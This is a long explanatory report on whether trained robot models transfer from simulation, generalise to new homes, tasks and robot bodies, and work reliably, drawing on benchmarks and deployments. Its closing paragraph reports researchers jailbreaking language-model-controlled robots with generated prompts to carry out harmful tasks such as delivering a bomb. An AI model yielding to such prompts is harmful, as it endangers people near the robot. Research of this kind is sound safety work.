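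Some of that loss occurred because Hickok's real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of the nine real ones. Weighing the real bin and matching the simulation to it would have removed part of the gap. The problem with the glasses in *X2Real* is harder to fix. When the robot missed in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold up, leaving the robot in a situation it had never seen.

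Simulation is better at predicting which policy will do best. It ranked Hickok's five policies in the correct order. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), it picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, even though the simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), three humanoid policies ranked in the same overall order in simulation and on the real robot, although two of them swapped places on one task. This can work with soft objects too. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

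But a simulator has to suit the robots and tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies in three existing simulators and in 1,115 real attempts. The average correlation between the simulated and real rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. In the best simulator, it rose to 0.875 after the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a little simulated data, presumably because the policies had adapted to the simulated images.

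Success rates also don't show how safely a robot behaves. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies on cluttered tables and cabinets, and success in simulation closely tracked real success, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation for the rate of safety violations was 0.09, or almost none. The simulated robot made the same kinds of mistakes as the real one, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but not equally often. A company could use such a simulator to choose a policy and identify possible mistakes, but it would need real trials to measure how often those mistakes happen.

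### Is simulation still unreliable for manipulation?

The strongest evidence against Goldberg's judgement is *MolmoB0T* (2026), which trained a policy called MolmoBot on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real robot data. Scripted planners produced the demonstrations using inverse kinematics and motion planning. This classical pipeline works well in simulation because the exact position of every object is available. The software varied the lighting, textures, cameras, friction and mass across more than 200,000 indoor scenes.

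In 120 real attempts at picking up and placing objects, across four settings, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. A version of MolmoBot with the same design as the older π0 reached 46.5% and did much better than π0, so much of the improvement comes from the simulated data. The comparison somewhat favours MolmoBot, because its training concentrated on this kind of task. *Physical AI* reports a similar result for a copy of π0 pretrained on 630,000 simulated trajectories. The copy matched the original even on long, dexterous tasks, but it needed further training on the tasks themselves.

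Doors were harder. A MolmoBot policy trained specially for pulling doors open grasped the handle in four of nine real attempts and opened the door in two, although hardware faults account for some of the failures. Real results also varied widely in *HANDFUL* (2026), which tested nine policies for grasping blocks with a robot hand. All nine did well in simulation, and the gap between simulated and real results was smaller for grasps with steadier contact.

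Goldberg's statement is therefore now too broad. Simulation is a good source of training data for picking up rigid objects and putting them down, where the result depends mostly on geometry. He is still right about work that depends on exactly how things slip, bend or jam. OpenAI showed with a robot hand in 2019 that simulated training for such work can transfer, but there is little public evidence that it does so reliably. A developer who wants a robot to plug in cables will probably still need measurements of the real cables and practice on them.

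## Can one model handle new tasks and different robot bodies?

A factory can measure its cables and let a robot practise on them, but nobody can do that for every job in a home, so a general-purpose robot brain would have to handle things its developers didn't prepare it for. Companies call any such ability "generalisation", though some kinds are much harder than others. The table shows how hard each kind is for a robot that has learned to put mugs in a cupboard.

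| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | A mug of a shape the robot has never handled |
| Rooms | The same job in a stranger's kitchen |
| Instructions | "Put away whatever I drank my coffee from" |
| Combinations of skills | Making coffee, using movements the robot knows from other jobs |
| Skills | Unscrewing a jar, if nothing in the training data involved twisting |
| Bodies | The same job with longer arms or a different gripper |

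UMI's cup policy worked with new cups and in new places in 2024, but it could do only one task. Most demonstrations show even less generalization. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that they usually feature robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, and it advises against assuming that skills transfer to other tasks or settings unless the developer has shown it.

### Thirty rented homes

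Figure tested Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robots that it announced on 17 September 2026, in new rooms with new objects. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that they did this "without any new training". The model had not been trained in these homes, but Figure had collected data on all three chores in other places, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains. Figure used this data to turn one pretrained model into three policies, one for each chore, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026).

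The robot got credit only for completing a whole chore, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. When tidying up, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A towel had to be fully folded and in the basket, and a made bed had to be flat, with the pillows and the corners of the quilt in the top third of the bed. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding didn't appear in the chore data.

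爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in blind tests. A model with the same design and chore data but no pretraining succeeded in 9%. (Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) gives 8%, but 9% fits the 522% improvement that 爱范儿 reports.) Because the scoring was strict, the 56% figure understates how reliably the robot handled each object. If it tidied rooms at that average rate, with 14 toys in each, it must have put away each toy correctly about 96% of the time.

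The pretraining data, called Index, records people's everyday activities. Neither model in the comparison started from a VLM, so the result supports Generalist's view that developers don't need one, but it doesn't show whether one would have helped. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a VLM and needed data from the place where it would work. With half as much chore data, Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did in one familiar place.

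No test chore made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, but that can still be many hours. Fox reports that Index grows by 35 minutes of human experience every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's data is more than 950 hours. Index also covers many homes. Figure's *Introducing Index* counted 116 different environments in every 1,000 hours, which presumably helps explain why the robot could cope with 30 more.

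Figure also published about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot that missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some people in the industry say Helix 2.5 doesn't generalise at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with Helix 2.5's large lead over the model without Index. However, Figure chose the homes, chores and objects itself.

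### Instructions that go against habit

In 2025, Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.5* reported a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen before. With π0.7, Ai and colleagues focused more on whether the robot follows instructions. They wrote 14 scenarios for four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each scenario had three to six instructions to follow in a row, including tidying things away, using furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed many more instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. The paper describes its success rate as high but shows it only in a chart, without giving a number.

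The team also tested unusually worded instructions. All three models could pick up a spoon when asked for a spoon, but π0.7 did much better than the other two when asked for the object "I would use to eat soup". Generated subgoal images improved its performance further.

Other instructions contradicted the robot's training data, in which rubbish went into the bin and dirty dishes into a tub. Ai and colleagues asked it to do the opposite with 12 objects. They also asked it to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only collected recordings of the reverse. π0.7 did far better than the older models on both tasks, but it needed the subgoal images for the second. These tests are better evidence of understanding than another kitchen-tidying demonstration, because a policy that ignores its instructions and repeats what it usually does in a scene would fail them.

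### Talking a robot through the air fryer

π0.7 could also do some short tasks for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones. Longer tasks were too difficult. Ai and colleagues write that simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato would not work, because such a job has several stages and can take five minutes.

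A person therefore coached the robot one step at a time. For loading the air fryer, the paper illustrates five instructions: grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in and close the fryer. The robot scored a point for each step except grasping the handle. People also coached it through emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel, which included turning the toaster's knob and fetching a plate from a cupboard. π0.5 and π0.6 did very badly on all three tasks even with coaching, because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

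Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a human coach. Nobody had to steer the arms, so teaching a task this way should take much less work than teleoperation. It's hard to say how much less, because the paper doesn't give the number of coaching sessions.

Robots still fail more often at new tasks than at familiar ones. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it trained on. It succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, and on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. None of the new tasks clearly required a movement that was missing from the training data. They mostly test new combinations of grasping, opening, pouring, wiping and pressing.

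### Fitting different robots into one network

A network usually has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but robots have different numbers of joints and cameras. In π0, Black and colleagues gave every command 18 numbers, enough for their largest robot, and filled the unused places with zeros, so a single arm that needs seven numbers gets eleven zeros. They also had the model ignore the inputs for missing cameras. For π0.7, the developers sometimes left out the rear camera during training, even when the robot had one. The prompt also includes whether the commands are joint angles or gripper positions.

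It is harder to make the numbers mean the same thing on every robot. Suppose an arm moves in a plane and has two equal links, with its joints at 30 and 60 degrees. If the links are 45 centimetres long instead of 30, the same angles put the hand 26 centimetres away from where it would have been. Commanding gripper positions instead of joint angles avoids this error. But when Ai and colleagues compared the two kinds of command on their older models, gripper positions gave no clear advantage on a new robot. Arms also differ in reach, weight and how their controllers respond.

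The first large test of sharing data between robots was Open X-Embodiment, in 2023. Google DeepMind and 20 other institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They converted the actions to a common format of seven numbers for the gripper but did not remove many other differences, so the same numbers could still produce quite different movements. Even so, in laboratories with little data, RT-1-X, a version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data, succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. It did no better than a model trained on a single laboratory's data when that laboratory already had plenty, and only the much larger RT-2-X benefited from sharing in those cases.

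Only about 400 hours of π0.5's training data came from the kind of mobile robot used in the tests. Physical Intelligence later removed other parts of the data and retrained the model to measure how much data from other robots had contributed.

| Data removed | Success in familiar conditions | Instructions followed outside the range of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web data | 82% | 80% |
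| Other robot bodies, from π0's training data | 67% | 67% |
| Stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 33% |

Removing either kind of data from other robots hurt performance more than removing the web data. Some of that loss may come from having less robot data, whatever body recorded it. The largest drop came from removing the data from robots placed in many homes, which fits the earlier evidence that varied scenes are especially valuable.

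### Folding shirts on industrial arms

Ai and colleagues tested transfer between robot bodies by giving π0.7 tasks recorded on other robots. Most of the recordings came from a light two-armed robot. The UR5e, an industrial arm, is longer and much heavier than that robot, and takes 20 commands a second instead of 50.

| Task | Robot that recorded it | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
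| Set a table | Several kinds | Light two-armed robot | All models did well |
| Put a pouch in a backpack, nest containers | Two UR5e arms | Light two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 much worse |
| Put shirts in a grocery bag | Light two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did far better than the older models |
| Fold towels and shirts | Light two-armed robot | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

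π0.7 sometimes changed its method to suit the robot's body. Operators of the light robot held the grocery bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. The single UR5e arm could reach over the bag and drop the shirt in from above. When folding, operators of the light robot often approached the cloth at an angle, while π0.7 grasped it vertically on the UR5e.

To put the shirt-folding result in context, the company recruited ten of its most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation. They had folded shirts with the light robot but never with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. A perfect score required three folds, each within five inches of the right place, and full marks for the final shape. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the work on average. π0.7, with subgoal images, succeeded 80% of the time and completed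 85.6%. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, although 25 out of 31 does, so the reported count may be slightly off.)

Matching expert operators is impressive, but the operators were on their first attempts and would probably improve with practice. Ai and colleagues don't say how many attempts the robot made. Even with 30, a score of 80% would be compatible with a true success rate of about 63% to 90%. π0.7 also had prior experience with the UR5e from other tasks, such as packing the backpack. The experiment therefore shows that a known skill can transfer to a known body, which is easier than controlling a body the model has never encountered.

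### Bodies that were not in the training data

The best evidence about completely new bodies comes from walking. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated about 1,000 simulated robots with different shapes, proportions and joints. The researchers trained policies on random subsets of these robots and tested the policies on robots left out of training. Policies trained on more bodies walked better on new ones, and adding bodies helped much more than adding data from the same bodies. The policy trained on the full set also controlled two real robots it had never trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1.

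That supports the idea that one model can control many robot bodies, but only for locomotion, which transfers unusually well from simulation. A simulator can easily produce a thousand walking robots, but nobody has a comparable collection of real arms and hands that have all handled the same objects.

Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, define the "embodiment gap" as the work needed to turn a shared model or dataset into movements that suit a particular body and its control system. Scale helps most with the knowledge least tied to motor control. A model can learn from the web what a cup is, and any robot can use that. But the same instruction to move a gripper slightly forward produces different pressure on different robots, and a model can't learn that difference from web data. For each robot, engineers still have to align cameras and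 controllers, adjust how it makes contact, and make sure it stops and recovers safely.

Three of the researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by what robots share and where most of the remaining work lies. They put no group in the category for safety and recovery, and concluded that safety and recovery are not yet a central subject of research on robot foundation models. The sorting involved a lot of judgement. All three agreed on what was shared for 16 of the groups, but they agreed on where most of the work remained for only 10.

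Researchers also report little about this work. When Domae and colleagues examined nine groups of systems more closely, they couldn't find counts of safety stops, interventions or recoveries for seven of them. They want developers to plot success against the effort spent on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, used 10 to 150 demonstrations to adapt to a new robot or task, and Track2Act used 400 teleoperated recordings. π0.7's shirt folding needed none on the UR5e, a real advance by this measure.

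The remaining engineering matters less when it can be spread over many identical robots. A company that sells 10,000 of them can align the cameras and tune the controller once for the whole design, then only check each machine. A small factory that wants to use a shared model on its one old arm has to pay for all of that work.

### How new are the new tasks?

The main doubt about these results is that a "new" task may closely resemble something in the training data, which outsiders can't inspect. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data is so varied that it may include a related skill under another label or as an incidental part of another task. For example, they had no robot recordings of the air fryer tasks, but similar appliances appeared in their human video and in datasets from elsewhere. However, they kept recordings from their generalisation tests out of the training data, which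 rules out the simplest form of leakage.

They reply that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of this kind of generalisation. If a user can get a task done by asking, it matters little in practice whether the behaviour is truly new. That is a fair answer for someone buying a robot, but it doesn't help anyone predict which requests will work. If success depends on having similar data, the robot could fail completely at a chore that few people record, and the buyer would find out only by trying it.

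Some of the results are harder to explain by similar examples in the training data. The recordings closest to moving food from the microwave to the fridge show food going the other way, so copying them would move the food in the wrong direction. The shirt folding is also fairly convincing, because a company knows which of its robots it has used to fold laundry. It is much harder to be sure that thousands of hours of video contain nothing similar to loading an air fryer. Tests by outsiders can also show worse results. In the *MolmoB0T* experiments, the older π0.5 failed most of its attempts to pick up and place objects.

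### Which grades robots have reached

Robots can now do chores they have trained on in new rooms and with new objects, though they still fail often. π0.7 also follows many new instructions. It can combine familiar skills to do short new tasks, and longer ones after coaching. There is no clear public case of a robot producing a new skill without a demonstration. But teaching robots by demonstration is getting much easier. A single demonstration of each task raised GR00T 2's success rate from 40% to 71%.

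Models can transfer some quite delicate tasks to a robot body already in their training data. For a new body, walking can transfer without further training, but handling objects has generally required some data from the new robot, such as the 30 minutes of play that DreamZero used. These experiments mostly changed one or two things at a time. Helix 2.5 worked in 30 unfamiliar homes, but on one kind of humanoid and with three chores it had been trained to do. π0.7 folded shirts on arms it had been trained to use for other tasks, with each shirt already flat on a table. A general-purpose brain would have to handle a new home, an unexpected request and an unfamiliar body at once.

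## Are trained robots reliable enough for ordinary work?

π0.7 folded shirts on industrial arms 80% of the time, which is a good result for an experiment, but a laundry would have to find and refold every fifth shirt. Ordinary work also tends to have many steps, and one failed step can spoil the rest. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

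pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish a ten-step job about 90% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will finish only about 60% of the time. To finish the job 99% of the time, it needs a 99.9% success rate on every step.

A robot that notices a failed step and tries again does much better. One retry at the same odds raises a step's success rate from 95% to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and the ten-step job then succeeds 97.5% of the time. But retrying works only if the failure leaves things roughly as they were, as when the robot drops a towel rather than an egg.

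Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test that opened to the public in November 2026, shows the same gap between steps and jobs. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes 16 whole jobs, such as making a latte, and 80 single steps that each start from a correct state. Claude Opus 5.5, controlling two free-floating grippers, completed 48.75% of the steps but only two of the jobs. If steps failed independently, with about five per job, the expected success rate would be 0.4875⁵, or less than 3%, so the agent did a little better than the formula predicts. Presumably some jobs were easier throughout, or it corrected some of its mistakes. When the same agent and eight others had to control a simulated two-armed robot through its joints, none of them finished a single job.

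Even a 99% success rate can be too low if a robot works all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day at that rate makes 100 mistakes. Whether that is acceptable largely depends on how quickly someone can fix them. If a robot does 60 tasks an hour with 99% success and a remote operator needs two minutes to fix each failure, the robot needs an average of 1.2 minutes of the operator's time per hour.

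| Failure rate | Failures per hour | Operator's time per hour | Robots per operator, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 21.6 | 43 minutes | 1 |
| 5% | 3 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 72 seconds | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 7 seconds | 500 |

The real numbers would be lower, because some failures happen at the same time. The table's figures also depend on the robot detecting its own failures. Raising the success rate by only four points, from 95% to 99%, cuts the labour by a factor of five.

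### What a short test can prove

Many published success rates come from ten or twenty attempts. For x successes in n attempts, with p = x/n, a standard 95% range for the true success rate (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 19 successes in 20 attempts, this gives 76% to 99%. A robot with that score could be nearly ready for a factory, or it could fail about one time in four.

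Demonstrating a high success rate takes many trials. If a robot never fails in n attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing 99% reliability at that confidence level therefore takes 299 successes in a row, and showing 99.9% takes almost 3,000. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

### GEN-1's 99%

Generalist announced GEN-1 on 2 April 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). The company says GEN-1 has an average success rate of 99%, using about an hour of robot data for each task, up from 64% for its previous model, GEN-0. Generalist gives success rates for three tasks and shows uninterrupted runs on six.

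| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Run without human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 times |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 times |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% | 100 times |
| Pack blocks | Not given | Not given | Not given | 1,800 times |
| Fold a T-shirt | Not given | Not given | Not given | 86 times |
| Sort car parts into kits | Not given | Not given | Not given | One hour |

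The advertised averages match the first three rows, so they describe three tasks, and Generalist doesn't publish the number of trials behind them. The long runs are more informative. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of 200 successes in a row, so either GEN-1 is better than 99% on boxes and vacuums or the company selected good runs. Selection can't explain the 1,800 successes in a row on blocks, because a 99% reliable robot would have about a one in 70 million chance of achieving that. GEN-1's true failure rate on that task must be far below 1%.

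GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 take about 34 seconds on identical boxes. It packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0.

Generalist acknowledges that not every task it attempted reached these rates, and that some tasks would need higher rates or more speed to be useful. The company also chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. The results are still good evidence that a trained robot can learn to do a simple, repetitive job reliably from a small amount of data on that job, which is what a factory needs. They are much weaker evidence that a robot would be reliable in a home, where the job changes every few minutes.

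### Practice on real robots

Demonstrations alone seldom make a policy this reliable because they rarely cover the mistakes the policy makes, so it also has to learn from its own attempts. GEN-1 learned partly this way. Physical Intelligence described its version of the method in November 2025, with a model called π*0.6.

The robot attempts a task, a person takes over by teleoperation when it gets into trouble, and somebody marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function V, learns from the recordings to predict how many more time steps the robot will need. It gives this as a negative number, with a large penalty if the attempt seems likely to fail. The software then rates each stretch of N steps by its advantage:

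A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose a robot making coffee has V = −200, so the network predicts that it will need 200 more steps. If V is −120 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If it fumbles and V is −190 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −40. Training labels movements with a high advantage as good and the rest as bad, and always labels the person's corrections as good. When the robot is working, the developers ask it for movements labeled good. π0.7's quality scores work in much the same way, except that people assign them.

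Physical Intelligence reported that this method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability. For example, a robot that went from 20 attempts an hour at 80% success to 36 at 90% would double its throughput, from 16 to about 32, and halve its failure rate.

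Halving the failure rate is a large gain for a robot that fails often, but cutting it from 10% to 1% takes more than three halvings, and the robot has fewer failures to learn from with each round of practice. Practice on one task also doesn't obviously help with the next. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans, which took the robots at least ten times as long as a person.

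### Tests by outsiders

The largest independent test so far suggests that robots are much less capable without practice. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts, parks and factories, in September and October 2026. For each comparison, an evaluator invented a task using whatever was at hand. Two of eight systems attempted it in turn from the same starting arrangement, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. *RoboArena* (2025) had introduced this kind of blind comparison with just over 600 pairs on one type of robot.

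Because evaluators invent their own tasks, a system could score well by drawing easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by estimating each system's ability θ and each task's difficulty β together, using

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A system has a 50% chance of completing a task that matches its ability and a 27% chance with a task one unit harder. If two systems both fail a task, its estimated difficulty rises, so each system's estimated ability falls less than it would if the other had succeeded.

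None of the eight systems succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, which included picking things up, opening and closing things, and handling cloth. Together they completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but only 0.4% at those rated 9 or 10. Language-model agents, which the evaluators gave no special robot training, did slightly better than the vision-language-action models (VLAs). In 901 direct comparisons, the agent got further in 394 and the VLA in 265.

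The five VLAs did far better in a second test, after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the test. π0.5 averaged 93.6% on a two-armed robot, but no policy completed any task on the humanoid. Results also varied strangely between tasks. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88% of attempts. A buyer therefore can't rely on a model's average, or on its success at a similar-looking job. The models' ranking on new tasks also poorly predicted their ranking after fine-tuning.

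Other tests fall between these extremes. RoboChallenge's Table30 has 30 real-world tasks, and its generalist track allows one model per type of robot. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports 45% for its own model on this track and 37% for the runner-up. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark with simulated and real robots, including tasks that combine familiar skills with new goals. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports scores on the real-robot version, RoboDojo-RC. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The models had five practice runs at each task and could keep their notes and code.

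| Test | Robot | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum, new tasks | Four real types | 13% in the best category |
| RoboColosseum, after fine-tuning | Real two-armed YAM | 93.6%, π0.5 |
| RoboColosseum, after fine-tuning | Real Franka arm | 84.0%, π0.5 |
| RoboColosseum, after fine-tuning | Real low-cost SO-101 arm | 82.4%, GR00T N1.7 |
| RoboColosseum, after fine-tuning | Real G1 humanoid | 0%, every policy |
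| Table30, one model per robot (June 2026) | Four real types | 45%, Qwen-RobotManip |
| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks | Real robots | About 10%, a language model |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Simulated G1 humanoid | 61%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Robots' Last Exam, whole jobs | Simulated two-armed robot | 0%, every model |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% includes perfect scores for playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor. The models did badly at housework. Across 90 attempts by all of them, Artificial Analysis counted five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

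Trained policies have nearly solved the simulated benchmark LIBERO, but high scores on it are poor evidence of reliability. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), changing the camera's position cut π0.5's success rate on the long tasks from 92.6% to 56.0%, and in a real workplace someone will eventually bump the camera out of position.

Leaderboards also change quickly, and a high rank needn't mean a reliable robot. In June, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported that the Chinese start-up Spirit AI had claimed first place on RoboArena. By October, a system from Manifold AI led RoboDojo-Agent with 46.58 points against GPT-6 Astra's 28.97, according to Leiphone's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the top two places in the combined index from Playground, which has followed five benchmarks since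 January 2025. The top policy now reaches 80% success on 43% of those benchmarks' tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

These language models are still slow and expensive. On the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, most of it spent on failed attempts. Only one attempt in ten succeeds, so each attempt must take about three minutes and cost $11.50. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the rate since September, the success rate will reach about 90% within a year, which would lower the cost per success to about $12. At the slower rate of the past two years, the success rate would reach only about 25%. The faster forecast is based on three months of data, and two model releases eight days apart account for much of the rise. Still, the models have improved enough that benchmark scores from the summer of 2026 are already out of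 date.

### Robots at work

The robots that do the most paid handling work are specialized. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that companies mostly used autonomous robots for moving around and for simple picking in controlled settings, where purpose-built systems already work well. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows a wide range of goods, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers. Ambi's package sorters and Waymo's cars also each do one kind of job.

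| Robot | Work | Speed compared with a person | Reliability | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Vulcan | Picks and stows warehouse goods | Close to human | Not published | Calls a person for items it can't handle |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch | Unloads cardboard boxes | Apparently faster | Over 99%, according to roboticists | An employee brings it to the container |
| Dyna | Folds towels and napkins | About 60% on napkins | 99% of towels accepted | None in a 24-hour napkin test |
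| Loki Robotics | Cleans campuses and offices | About a tenth, taking out rubbish | Not published | Remote operators handle many unusual cases |

Dyna provides the best-documented case of a trained model doing delicate work for paying customers. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. In the 24-hour test, the robot folded over 850 napkins with 99.4% success, or about five failures. It averaged about 100 seconds per napkin. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would take a full minute per napkin. The towels and napkins are also more uniform than a family's laundry.

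Physical Intelligence comes closest to showing one developer's models at work in many industries. In October 2026, it listed customers in farming, cooking, dairy and warehousing, each using a model fine-tuned for its own job. One customer, Actor, had an autonomous wheel loader filling a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah, with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence didn't publish success rates, the number of robots or how often people stepped in, so there is no way to tell how many of these projects save labour.

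Shipments of humanoid robots have grown much faster than the evidence that the robots do useful work. Rachman and colleagues put shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026, a 33-fold rise but still a small number beside the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use. A robot counts as shipped when it leaves the factory, whether it is meant for a production line, a laboratory or a stage show. To measure useful work, companies would have to report hours worked, tasks completed and human interventions for each robot.

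Slow robots can partly compensate by working longer hours. Rivière and Denain estimate that most robots are three to ten times slower than people, but note that a robot can work 20 hours a day. At that schedule, a robot can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. In an hour-long demonstration, Figure's humanoid sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, so in 20 hours it would do about five hours of human work. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can spend all afternoon on the laundry while its owner is out.

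### Batteries, parts and prices

Even a perfect policy would be limited by the robot's hardware, which improves more slowly than software. CSET says batteries, motors, sensors and actuators (the parts that turn power into movement) are slow to improve. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge. A legged robot with the same endurance would need ten charges for a 20-hour day, so a factory would have to swap batteries or buy spare robots. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours, which is another reason to use them with a general-purpose brain.

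Supply chains add to the problem. CSET finds that many robot parts earn slim margins, which discourages new companies from competing with established makers. Each robot company also has its own design, so suppliers can't make one standard joint or hand in very large numbers, and prices stay high. A model that could run many bodies could help indirectly, by giving robot makers less reason to design everything themselves.

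Rivière and Denain list prices of $13,500 for a Unitree G1, $20,000 or $500 a month for 1X's Neo, and $130,000 for Figure's humanoid. They think a home robot that did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. At $500 a month, a robot that did one useful hour of work a day would cost about $16 an hour, not counting the time its owner spent fixing its mistakes.

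Large models also create a hardware problem, because a robot that runs one on a remote computer depends on its network connection. Most of Physical Intelligence's early customers ran the model this way, and some had connection problems. A robot that loses its connection while pouring from a kettle needs a safe way to stop.

### Safety around people

Companies have mostly kept powerful robots away from people. Vulcan works in an area that people don't enter, and full-size walking robots are a danger to anyone nearby if they fall. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, also covers robots that share a space with workers. Such a robot can slow down and stop as somebody approaches, or limit the force of any contact. Engineers can test both safeguards without knowing how the robot's policy works, so they are especially useful when the policy is a neural network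 that nobody can fully check.

These measures work less well for general-purpose robots. A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so it can't be shut off as safely as an arm bolted to a table. A limit on contact force also doesn't prevent a robot from handing a child a knife or leaving a pan on a hot stove. In RoboColosseum, evaluators stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on one drawer task after a single attempt, and GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task after nine attempts, because they judged it unsafe to continue.

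A robot can also cause harm by misunderstanding a request. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home resident asking a humanoid for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot that misjudged "toasty" could scald her even if it made every movement correctly. The ability to improvise adds to this risk. Generalist says that GEN-1 shakes bags to settle their contents and reaches for falling objects without specific training. The company accepts that such behaviour can be a liability, because users also care about what a robot should not do. A robot that usefully reaches for a falling towel might also reach for a knife falling next to somebody's hand.

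Some people will give robots harmful instructions on purpose. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used automatically generated prompts to get past the safeguards of three robots controlled by language models, including a commercial robot dog. They succeeded with every harmful task they tried, such as delivering a bomb. Newer models may be harder to trick, but language models have since become some of the highest-ranked robot controllers.

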